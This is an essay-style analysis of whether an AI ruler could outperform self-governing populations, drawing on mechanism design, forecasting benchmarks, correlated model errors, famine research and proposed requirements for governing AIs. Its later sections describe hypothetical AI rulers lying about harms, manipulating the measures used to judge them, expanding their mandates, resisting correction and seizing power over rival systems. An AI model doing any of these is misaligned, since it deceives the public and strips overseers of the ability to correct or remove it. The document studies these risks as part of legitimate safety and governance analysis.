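The tax also deters towns from understating the bridge's value. Suppose the first town really values the bridge at 60, so the ruler should build it. The third town could stop the project by reporting 0, which would save it 20. But the other two would lose a combined gain of 25, so the third town would owe a tax of 25.

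Collusion can defeat the scheme. In the original case, suppose the first and second towns both report 100. Removing either report would not change the decision to build the bridge, so neither town pays the tax. If the first town then pays the second 10 for its help, the first ends up 10 better off and the second 5 better off, while the third loses 20. The ruler also can't simply refund the tax to the towns, because a town might change its report to increase its refund.

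This also depends on the ruler keeping its own rules. If the first town suspects that admitting it values a bridge at 50 will lead the ruler to raise its other taxes next year, it has a reason to report less. Soviet planners created the same problem when they based next year's target on this year's output, which led managers to hide what their factories could do.

The towns also have to trust the ruler's calculations, since each town's tax depends on what the others reported. The same weakness affects the sealed-bid second-price auction, which *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) uses as an example of central computation with dispersed information. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders can safely offer what the item is worth to them, unless the auctioneer can invent a second bid just below the top one.

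A superintelligence could catch crude exaggeration by estimating the bridge's value from travel records. But residents who knew this could make pointless ferry trips to inflate the estimate, an example of Goodhart's law. Capable AIs might also help the towns mislead the ruler. The more a ruler could do with an honest answer, the more people would lose by giving one to a ruler they did not trust. The incentive to lie disappears only if people can see that the ruler keeps its promises.

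### Wants that prices never show

APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) reports that the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu asked whether AI undermines the strongest case against central planning, which is Hayek's. He imagined an AI with the data from every recorded transaction, which would "surely bury Hayek". Some AI developers disagree. In a statement quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek and argues that central planning fails however intelligent the planner is, because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and private.

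Conversations with AI systems are better evidence for Sandbu's side than transactions, because they could reveal much more than what people bought. Over a billion people now use these systems, many of them every day, and they discuss their health, work and plans. Suppose an elderly woman has stopped walking to the shops because there is nowhere to rest on the way. No price reflects her wish for a bench, and sales figures omit people who want a product but are too poor to buy it. Any of them might tell a chatbot what they want. The Cosmos Institute quotes Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, as arguing that an AI could take in what a great many people, perhaps everyone, know and want, which no person or group could do.

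An AI that reads each message separately does not have to lump the woman's street together with any other. This is the most direct answer to Hayek, who thought a central authority would have to rely on statistics that leave out local differences.

People confide in an assistant because it works for them, and they might speak less freely if it also set their taxes. Telling an AI what one wants also reveals less than buying it, because a buyer has to give something up. And an AI might reduce the knowledge it draws on. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people add a little to what their community knows when they work out their own situation, and AI advice replaces that work.

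Defenders of markets reply, more fundamentally, that many wants do not exist until people choose. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* observes that people may not know what they would pick until somebody offers it. Hayek made a related point in 1968, describing competition as a "procedure for discovering facts" that would otherwise remain unknown or unused (quoted in VoxEU).

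The Cosmos Institute gives the Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, over the objections of the rest of the company. If the product itself created some of the demand, nobody could have found that demand by asking people beforehand.

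The example shows that somebody has to try things, but not that only private firms can. A superintelligence that had noticed the stereos on the beach might have made the same guess as Morita, and it could have tested the guess by selling a few thousand players. Cottrell and Cockshott propose that a planned economy set aside an innovation budget for such experiments and divide it among several agencies, so that an inventor turned down by one can apply to another. If a single ruler judged every proposal itself, a rejected inventor would have no one else to apply to.

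Some decisions are also easier to test than others. The ruler could find out whether people want a new bus route by running the service for six months and counting the passengers. It could not test a dam this way, so it would have to rely on what people expect to want once their valley is flooded.

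## Can one AI outdo a whole population?

An AI ruler that cannot collect everyone's local knowledge might still be clever enough to do without some of it. Defenders of self-government sometimes reply that no single AI could ever match the pooled intelligence of a whole population.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds an unusual version of this view, in which superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things no person can do alone. The talk's abstract, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, adds markets. He also cites Kaizen, a Japanese approach to factory work introduced after the Second World War. Line workers received carefully chosen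 information about the wider production process and used it to improve their own steps, though none knew everything about making a car.

Weyl thinks such groups depend on common knowledge, which people have when they all know something and know that the others know it. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody acts on it until a child laughs in public.

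These examples show that a group can far exceed its members, but not that nothing can exceed the group. A market is better than any person at setting millions of prices, but it cannot draft a law or diagnose a patient, so it is not superintelligent in the usual sense. Weyl, however, judges a system more by whether it monitors itself and adapts than by whether it can do what people do. He also wants AI to work inside these collective systems, where people's reactions can correct it. His argument therefore counts more against an AI that is cut off from the people it governs than against a powerful one.

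The bold claim is also too vague to test as stated. It could mean that a population is better than any AI at solving hard problems, at forecasting, or at knowing what its own members want, and the evidence differs across these abilities.

### Hard problems

The claim is weakest for hard problems. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found while working with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and few groups are better at pooling their work, because they publish it, check it and build on it.

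The result is less one-sided than it sounds. The proof extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement, and a separate proof of that statement, found without AI, was announced the same day. Claude also worked with a mathematician and had learned its mathematics from what mathematicians wrote. This help affects who deserves the credit, but it matters less for government, since an AI ruler could read the same books and consult the same mathematicians.

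Proofs suit AI partly because one success is enough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) gives a sense of how much this helps. The best model in the study answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so anybody who could recognise a correct answer could have reached that score by choosing among the models' answers.

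A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI can try thousands of proofs and keep one that works. Engineers can partly test a bridge design in the same way. But nobody can check in advance whether a pension reform will work as its designers expect, so an AI that generated a thousand reforms would need another way to choose among them.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to the daily work of government, because most policies depend on predictions. The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of estimating how likely events are. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known.

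ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

In 2024 expert forecasters, known as superforecasters, clearly beat the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported that their lead had shrunk to 0.017 points and extrapolated a tie for November 2026. In July 2026, four months before the projected tie, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction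 markets.

The overall scores were close. Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models, reported scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own fourth-placed model that month. Epoch AI explains that a perfect forecaster scores 100 on this scale and an uninformed guesser scores 50.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams of them do better. The Forecasting Research Institute also calls the age of these forecasts a weakness, and planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

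A tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem, because ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same new questions as the AI bots each season. The Pros can discuss the questions together, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against the Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. The last column of the table converts the scores into percentages.

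| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Bots' probability for what happened, where the Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest.

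A population is much larger than ten professionals, but fewer studies compare AI with large crowds. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), found no detectable difference in accuracy between the pooled forecasts of 12 language models and those of 925 people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, got a very different result with three models of about the same age, which could not search for news. On 568 questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 and the best model scored 0.161 (lower is better).

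Newer models that can search do much better. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares four of these models' forecasts for all 104 matches with the betting odds. The best model scored 0.471 and the market 0.469, where lower is better. Giving equal chances to a win, a draw and a loss would score 0.667.

The models tied with the market partly by using its odds. Their probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds, and three of the four lost money when they bet against the favourite. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) estimates from two years of ForecastBench rounds that models add hardly anything the market price does not already reflect. It finds that superforecasters add much more, though it has only one round of human forecasts.

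An AI that replaced the crowd would lose this help. Betting odds exist because many people risk money on what they know, and news exists because reporters gather it. Without either, models forecast badly. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only its training data, scored 0.273 on 208 prediction-market questions (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

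The best AI forecasters are about level with the best small teams of people, and with markets whose prices the AIs can see. The AIs may soon pull ahead, since the Metaculus bots went from 20 points behind to almost even in about a year. A defence of democracy that needs people to remain the better forecasters could therefore soon fail.

### What people want

An AI cannot know what people want better than they do, because their own answers are the standard. It could still come closer to those answers than elections and politicians do.

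Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted each person's answers to a long social survey (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). The predictions matched people's answers 69 percent of the time. That is better than it sounds, because people matched their own answers only 81 percent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later.

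*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) reviews projects that apply this kind of prediction to politics. In one of these, *Generative Social Choice*, Sara Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short list of statements that together represented a group's opinions on abortion policy. Eighty-four percent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

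In another project, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues used a survey about proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They found that language models predicted a person's choices better than the assumption that people support whatever their own side proposes. A small sample of real answers combined with the models' predictions also estimated everyone's preferences more accurately than the sample alone.

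A model that had interviewed a district's voters could plausibly describe their views better than the person they elected, though nobody has tested this directly. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state politicians for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) and found that politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were on the issues in the survey.

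An AI might describe a population's disagreements less well than its average opinion. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate respondents to an American election survey. Its answers were about right on average but varied too little. A ruler that relied on such a model could believe that nearly everyone would tolerate a policy that a large minority hated.

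All these methods also start from people's own answers, so they cannot replace asking people. Even a correct prediction cannot replace a vote. Lazar and Manuali argue that people who disagree deeply need a fair and open procedure to settle the matter, and that a model's forecast of their choices is no substitute for one. Someone who loses a referendum can at least see that the other side had more votes, but would have to trust the AI if it had merely predicted the result.

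### A million copies of one AI

A supporter of AI rule can challenge the whole comparison by pointing out that one AI could run as a million copies. It could assign one to every street, or have thousands work on the same problem. It would then match a population in numbers, but it would be as reliable as a population only if the copies made different mistakes.

So far, copies of an AI mostly make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a language model bet against one another on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between the errors of two copies was about 0.7, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies to hardly more. Ten copies trading together got 67.6 percent of the questions right, no better than one copy alone.

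Part of the cause seems to be the training stage in which developers teach a model to favour answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.56 before this stage and 0.80 after it. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate. An AI ruler could also assign its copies different roles, and perhaps do it better. The experiments used small models and a quiz built around popular misconceptions, so the figures for a superintelligence could be quite different.

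Combining models from several companies adds less independent judgment than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The nine were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, depending on the data set. In the main test, when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. If the models had been independent, the rate would have been about 1 in 5,000.

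| Group | Worth this many independent judges |
|---|---|
| 10 copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 1.4 |
| 10 models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | 2.2 |
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 10 people (Kohli) | 4.0 to 5.8 |

The two studies used different tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row is also biased in people's favor because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared could not count as a mistake.

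Models also gave similar answers in other tests. The World Cup models made the same top pick in 92 percent of matches. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites.

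Jo (2026) warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such figures depend on the baseline used. Two models may agree more than chance predicts simply because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. This is a fair criticism of some studies, but Kohli allowed for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item. Difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the main panel's shortfall.

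Better models may not solve the problem either. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that the largest study of the subject, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) by Elliot Kim and colleagues, covered more than 300 models and found that errors were most correlated among the larger and more accurate ones. But more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, and either effect could outweigh the other.

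### How accurate the copies would have to be

A simple model shows how accuracy and correlation trade off. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, if each member of a very large group has error variance *v* and any two members' errors have correlation *r*, the average of their estimates is left with an error variance of:

remaining error = v × r

Suppose people have *v* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, so *r* × *v* is 0.1. If the AI's copies have a correlation of 0.6, they do better than the people only if 0.6 × their *v* is less than 0.1, which means their *v* must be below about 0.17.

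| Correlation between copies | Copies win if their *v* is below | Typical error of one copy, as a share of one person's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 35% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a government's decisions, and they will vary between questions. For example, if people's errors had a correlation of 0.3, copies with a correlation of 0.6 would do better whenever *v* was below 0.5.

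Even so, the model rules out the bold claim as a general rule, because nothing in statistics prevents a single AI from beating a population. On a question such as how much revenue a new tax will raise, a superintelligence's errors could easily be less than a third of the size of an ordinary person's, and its copies would then beat the population at every correlation in the table. But on whether a particular street floods, a copy that has never seen the street may be no more accurate than a resident, and a crowd of residents would then beat a crowd of copies by a wide margin.

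The model also suggests that combining people and AI is often better than choosing between them. If each group has a remaining error variance of 0.1 and the two err independently, averaging their estimates gives an error variance of (0.1 + 0.1)/4, or 0.05, half that of either group alone.

People can remain useful even when the AI is much better. Suppose the AI's estimate has a variance of 0.02 and the people's estimate still has a variance of 0.1. A plain average of the two has a variance of 0.03, which is worse than the AI alone. But if the AI's estimate gets five times the weight of the people's, the variance falls to about 0.017.

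This benefit disappears if the AI and the people tend to make the same mistakes. In the last example, the people's estimate adds nothing to the AI's once the correlation between their errors rises above about 0.45. Spiro found some evidence of a shared pattern in their errors. Before ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus crowd was too high or too low on largely the same subjects on which the models were later biased, perhaps because models learn from what people write. But the comparison covered only five subject areas, and the match did not hold for later questions.

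### A population with AI of its own

People who governed themselves would also have AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI that rules and a population that uses AI. The Free Systems essay *Building Political Superintelligence*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, describes what such a population might look like. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see what is happening, understand trade-offs and challenge those in power. He does not expect these tools to settle conflicts over values.

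Hall's plan has three layers. The information layer would make voters and officials better informed. He cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that when local newspapers covered American representatives more closely, voters knew more about them and the representatives worked harder. In the representation layer, everyone would have an AI delegate to follow council meetings, report what elected representatives do and suggest how to vote. The governance layer consists of rules that make the delegates answer to their users instead of to the companies that run them.

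Hall acknowledges that the technology is far from this. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website more easily than newspapers or other parties' material. In another of his experiments, small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal reversed an AI's advice on how to vote. He also asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, and they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while achieving almost nothing.

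The model above also implies that AI advice could make the public as a whole judge worse, even while each person judges better, if everybody consults similar models. Suppose the advice halves the variance of each person's error, from 1 to 0.5, but raises the correlation between people's errors from 0.1 to 0.3. The error variance that remains after averaging across the population then rises from 0.1 to 0.15 (0.5 × 0.3). Hall's plan would work best if people used different AIs and kept checking them against what they knew themselves.

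Spiro looked for this effect on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but a general movement towards the truth could explain the shift. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had about a one in four chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters who may be less likely than most people to adopt a chatbot's opinion.

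AI can also help people pool their views without first making them think alike. Taiwan's government has used Polis, a platform where people post short statements and vote on each other's. It groups users by how they vote and shows where the groups agree. Weyl values such tools because they create common knowledge, so users learn what their opponents believe. People can misjudge those beliefs. In research mentioned in Columbia Data Science Institute's account of a second talk, people badly overestimated how willing their opponents were to tolerate violence.

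The most thorough test of AI in deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that law gets its legitimacy from discussion among free and equal citizens. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and shows the group the winning statement. The members then criticise it, and the machine writes a revised version.

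More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to dissenting members' objections. The machine's advantage was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. But a machine can mediate for thousands of groups at once, which trained mediators cannot do.

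A statement that everyone in a group can accept may still be wrong about the river. The Habermas Machine uses the same kind of preference prediction that an AI ruler would need, but its users see the result, can object to it and have the last word. Lazar and Manuali want language models kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They see more promise in using them to strengthen the public debate in which people inform themselves and hold their leaders to account.

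## How mistakes are found and undone under one ruler and under many

An AI ruler and a self-governing population would both make mistakes, and the harm depends on how long the mistakes last as well as how many there are. In an earlier example, an AI made mistakes a fifth as often as a human government but did as much harm, because each of its mistakes lasted five times as long.

### Popper's test

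The philosopher Karl Popper preferred to ask how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage" (quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*). He thought political theorists since Plato had been wrong to start by asking who should rule. In a 1987 essay for Der Spiegel, he wrote that there are only two forms of state, distinguished by whether the people can get rid of their government without bloodshed.

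A mediocre coalition that people can remove passes this test, but a brilliant king does not. Popper accepted that removable governments sometimes choose badly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his politics grew out of his view of science, in which knowledge advances through criticism. If policies are guesses, people need a way to discard the bad ones.

Of Alexander's proposals, President Claude passes the test of whether a ruler's mistakes can be undone, as long as voters can actually remove it, while a permanent Night Watchman fails even if it keeps the peace well.

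However, passing the test once is not enough. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* discusses what happens if the rulers who lose office believe in democracy but their successors do not. For example, voters could dismiss President Claude and elect someone who abolishes elections.

### Four steps from harm to remedy

Before people can correct a mistake, somebody has to notice the harm and report it to those who can act. Enough of them then have to agree on the cause and be able to change the policy or the ruler.

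China's famine of 1958–61 shows how a government can fail to find and undo its mistakes. Villagers knew they were starving, but local officials, afraid of missing their targets, reported huge harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, puts the deaths at nearly 30 million and blames the three-year delay in correcting the policy on the lack of opposition parties, a free press and competitive elections.

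Each of the four ways an AI ruler could fail would mainly block a different step in finding and undoing mistakes. In the earlier example, the ruler cut spending on flood defences and a town flooded.

| Failure | Step it mainly blocks | What happens after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Noticing the harm | Residents come to see floods as a normal part of life |
| Lying | Reporting it | Parliament reads that the damage was minor |
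| Error | Agreeing on the cause | The ruler sincerely blames a freak storm, using the same faulty model that misjudged the river |
| Self-interest | Changing course | The ruler knows the cause but keeps the money for its data centres |

One blocked step can make a mistake last for decades. Suppose each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of working in any year, and people correct a mistake only in a year when all four work. The chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so a mistake lasts about two and a half years on average. If lying cuts the chance of accurate reporting to 10 percent, the average rises to about 20 years. Even if the other three steps worked perfectly, the average would still be ten years.

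### What happens when a leader dies

A ruler's effect on the economy is hard to measure because the economy also affects who rules and for how long. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The economy did not determine when these leaders died, so the change of leader probably caused any lasting change in growth that followed. Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

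Growth changed more around these deaths than it usually did. A one-standard-deviation improvement in leader quality raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was 2.1 points among autocrats, and it was strongest where they ruled without political parties or a legislature. Democracies showed no detectable effect, although the sample included too few democratic leaders to rule out a modest one.

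China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and then grew by 2.4 percent. Jones and Olken warn that such cases could be coincidences. *Leader Value Added*, a later study, notes that their method shows that leaders matter in general, but not what any particular leader contributed.

On average, growth was about the same after a leader's death as before it, so new leaders were no better as a group than the ones they replaced. A leader's time in office did not predict the change in growth either, so the study does not support the idea that rulers get steadily worse. It does show that a lot depends on the quality of an unchecked ruler. Over 25 years, an autocrat one standard deviation better than average would leave a country about two thirds richer than an average one would, and an autocrat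 one standard deviation worse would leave it about 40 percent poorer. Unlike a bad autocrat, a bad AI would not eventually be removed by death.

### Do democracies grow faster?

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied whether democracies do better overall, a question Jones and Olken did not address. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, they followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it.

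Countries often become democratic after a slump, so a simple comparison could mix the effect of democracy with the effects of the slump. Acemoglu and colleagues used three methods to separate them. They adjusted for each country's recent income and permanent characteristics, modelled which countries were likely to become democratic, and used waves of democratisation in the surrounding region, which can push a country towards democracy whatever the state of its own economy. All three methods gave similar results. Twenty-five years after becoming democratic, a country's income per person was 20 to 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, apparently because of more investment, better schooling and health care, economic reforms and less unrest.

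Other economists have reanalysed the data with different results. Eberhardt, in a comment also called *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, found that the result was sensitive to omitting a few observations, and estimated an effect about half as large. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel Metrics*, corrected for statistical bias and found a larger effect.

The pattern may also have reversed. In *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, Narita (2025) estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. To isolate democracy's effect, he uses historical influences on countries' institutions, such as death rates among European settlers. Satellite images of night lights, which governments cannot easily falsify, gave a similar result.

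The size of Narita's estimate is a reason to doubt it. He puts the political difference between China and the United States at three standard deviations, which would imply a growth gap of 6.6 percentage points a year. That is nearly all of the actual gap, and it leaves little to be explained by poorer countries' advantage in copying existing technology. But controlling for countries' initial income barely changed his results.

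In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) tested how well the standard method detects democracy's effect on income. He randomly paired countries' actual income records with other countries' political histories, added an effect of known size, and checked how often the method found it. The method was reliable only when the added effect made countries at least 16 percent richer. If the true effect is small, a statistically significant estimate may be far too large or have the wrong sign. The evidence on growth is therefore too uncertain to settle much about human governments, and it can settle even less about AI ones.

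### Famine as a test of correction

Average growth is also a poor measure of how well a country corrects its worst mistakes. Sen argues that people may hardly miss democracy when things go well, and that its protective value becomes clear in a disaster. He famously claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Governments can prevent famine fairly easily, for example by giving poor people paid work so that they can buy food. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and newspapers has a strong reason to do so.

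Later research supports a weaker version of the claim. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) counts 35 deadly famines between 1972 and 2000, nine of them in democracies. The famines in democracies killed about 43,000 people each on average, compared with 82,000 for those in autocracies. Plümper and Neumayer argue that an elected government can lose votes by providing relief, because people who are not hungry have to pay higher taxes or food prices. If few people are hungry, the government may gain more by doing nothing.

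The Indian state of Bihar came close to this in 1966 and 1967. Its government put off declaring a famine, and it took a new government, which came in after an election, to declare one. Official records, which are unreliable, imply between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths. The election helped correct the mistake, but too late for many people.

The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) finds that most big famines have struck countries with little freedom of expression. The exceptions were usually smaller, or struck minorities or countries whose governments were too weak to respond. Elections and newspapers therefore seem to protect people well against enormous mistakes, but give less protection to groups whose votes no government needs. An AI ruler that cared equally about everyone would have no such reason to neglect these groups.

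### How far the comparison carries over

An AI ruler could also avoid some of the problems that led to China's famine. It could measure crops by satellite and read villagers' messages instead of relying on frightened officials. An AI whose goal was to feed people would probably have noticed the famine within weeks and changed the policy.

These advantages help only if the ruler can recognise the mistake and wants to correct it. Otherwise, the information has to reach somebody who can overrule the ruler, and an AI's superior knowledge gives it more ways to prevent that. A capable AI also might not need the soldiers and officials that human autocrats depend on.

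The evidence from human autocrats suggests that checks limit the damage when a ruler turns out badly, provided people can operate them. It gives no estimate of how likely an AI is to govern badly. Supporters of handing power to an AI can argue that human autocrats vary because of how they came to power, and that careful testing would keep bad AIs out of office. That is possible, but nobody has a sample of AI rulers from which to measure how much they vary.

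### When every check needs the same understanding

Rost doubts that people could operate the usual checks on a superintelligence. His April 2026 paper proposes six requirements for any AI that governs:

- **Legitimacy:** Citizens can assess and accept the justification for its power.
- **Accountability:** It has to explain its actions and can face penalties for them.
- **Corrigibility:** People can correct it or shut it down.
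- **Non-domination:** People can effectively contest its decisions.
- **Subsidiarity:** It decides only what lower levels of government cannot handle.
- **Resilience:** The rest of government keeps working if it fails.

Rost applies these to a superintelligence with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as checking whether states obey a treaty. Human institutions can override it and must regularly renew its mandate. He also assumes it at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds would remain even if alignment largely succeeded.

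The AI fails four of the six requirements whatever the details of its design. Better institutions might solve the problems of subsidiarity (the AI tends to expand its role) and resilience (relying on a single system is dangerous). Legitimacy and non-domination are harder, and Rost thinks they need new political theory. He treats accountability and corrigibility as depending mainly on technical progress.

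The AI's role could expand without anyone plotting it. As the opening section described, an AI that does good work may be given more and more tasks. It might also exceed its mandate in a crisis, succeed, and receive permission afterwards. And because policies affect one another, an AI in charge of one area could always find reasons to manage others.

Human institutions already struggle to police such boundaries. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law should be left to member states, and if enough of them do, the European Commission has to review it. Twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a proposed law on collective action by workers. The Commission could legally have gone ahead, and when it withdrew the proposal, it gave lack of support among governments as the reason.

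Rost's most important argument is that separate checks can fail together. A central bank publishes its reasoning, answers legislators' questions, and can lose its leaders if it performs badly. If its reasoning is obscure, legislators can still judge its answers and replace the governor. But people might not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, judge its answers, or tell whether it deserved a penalty.

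Suppose each of three checks misses 30 percent of bad decisions. If the misses are independent, 2.7 percent get past all three. But if every check misses exactly the bad decisions that overseers cannot understand, 30 percent get past, and adding more checks of the same kind does not help.

One objection is that Rost takes his requirements from democratic theory and applies them to a ruler he has defined as beyond human understanding, so the ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the framework is not rigged, because it gives varied results for existing institutions. This answers only part of the objection, because the people who oversee those institutions have abilities similar to those of the people who run them.

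A stronger objection is that people can often judge results without understanding how someone achieved them. Passengers who cannot check a pilot's calculations still know whether the plane landed. Rost takes this seriously, but points out that a ruler changes the world in ways that make it hard to tell what would have happened otherwise, and that it could influence the measures people use to judge it. He suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcome. By that standard, flood defences would be a better task than a pension reform whose effects take 40 years to appear.

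Better interpretability could restore several checks at once if people cannot follow the AI's reasoning only because they lack the tools to read it. If they could not follow it even with perfect tools, they would need help from something more capable than themselves.

### AIs that check one another

Other AIs are the obvious source of that help. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different objectives could restrain each other, but does not analyse the idea.

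Rival AIs need strength as well as insight to prevent one of them from seizing power. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that this requires many different parties to control AI at every stage of its development, and no new generation to be strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. The essay considers these conditions unlikely to be met, because advanced AI is expensive to run and wide distribution makes misuse easier. A reply predicts messy rivalry instead, since dozens of organisations are competing and overwhelming military strength did not give the United States political control of Vietnam or Afghanistan.

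The essay also considers a single AI that protects democracy and refuses any order to undermine it. This AI would have to resist attempts to change its mind, including attempts to fix a mistake in its design. Alexander's Kemalist AI would have the same problem.

Rival AIs could help people judge arguments they could not assess alone. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models defended opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. But the models could support their claims with quotations that a tool had verified, and no comparable check exists for a forecast of what a tax will do in 20 years.

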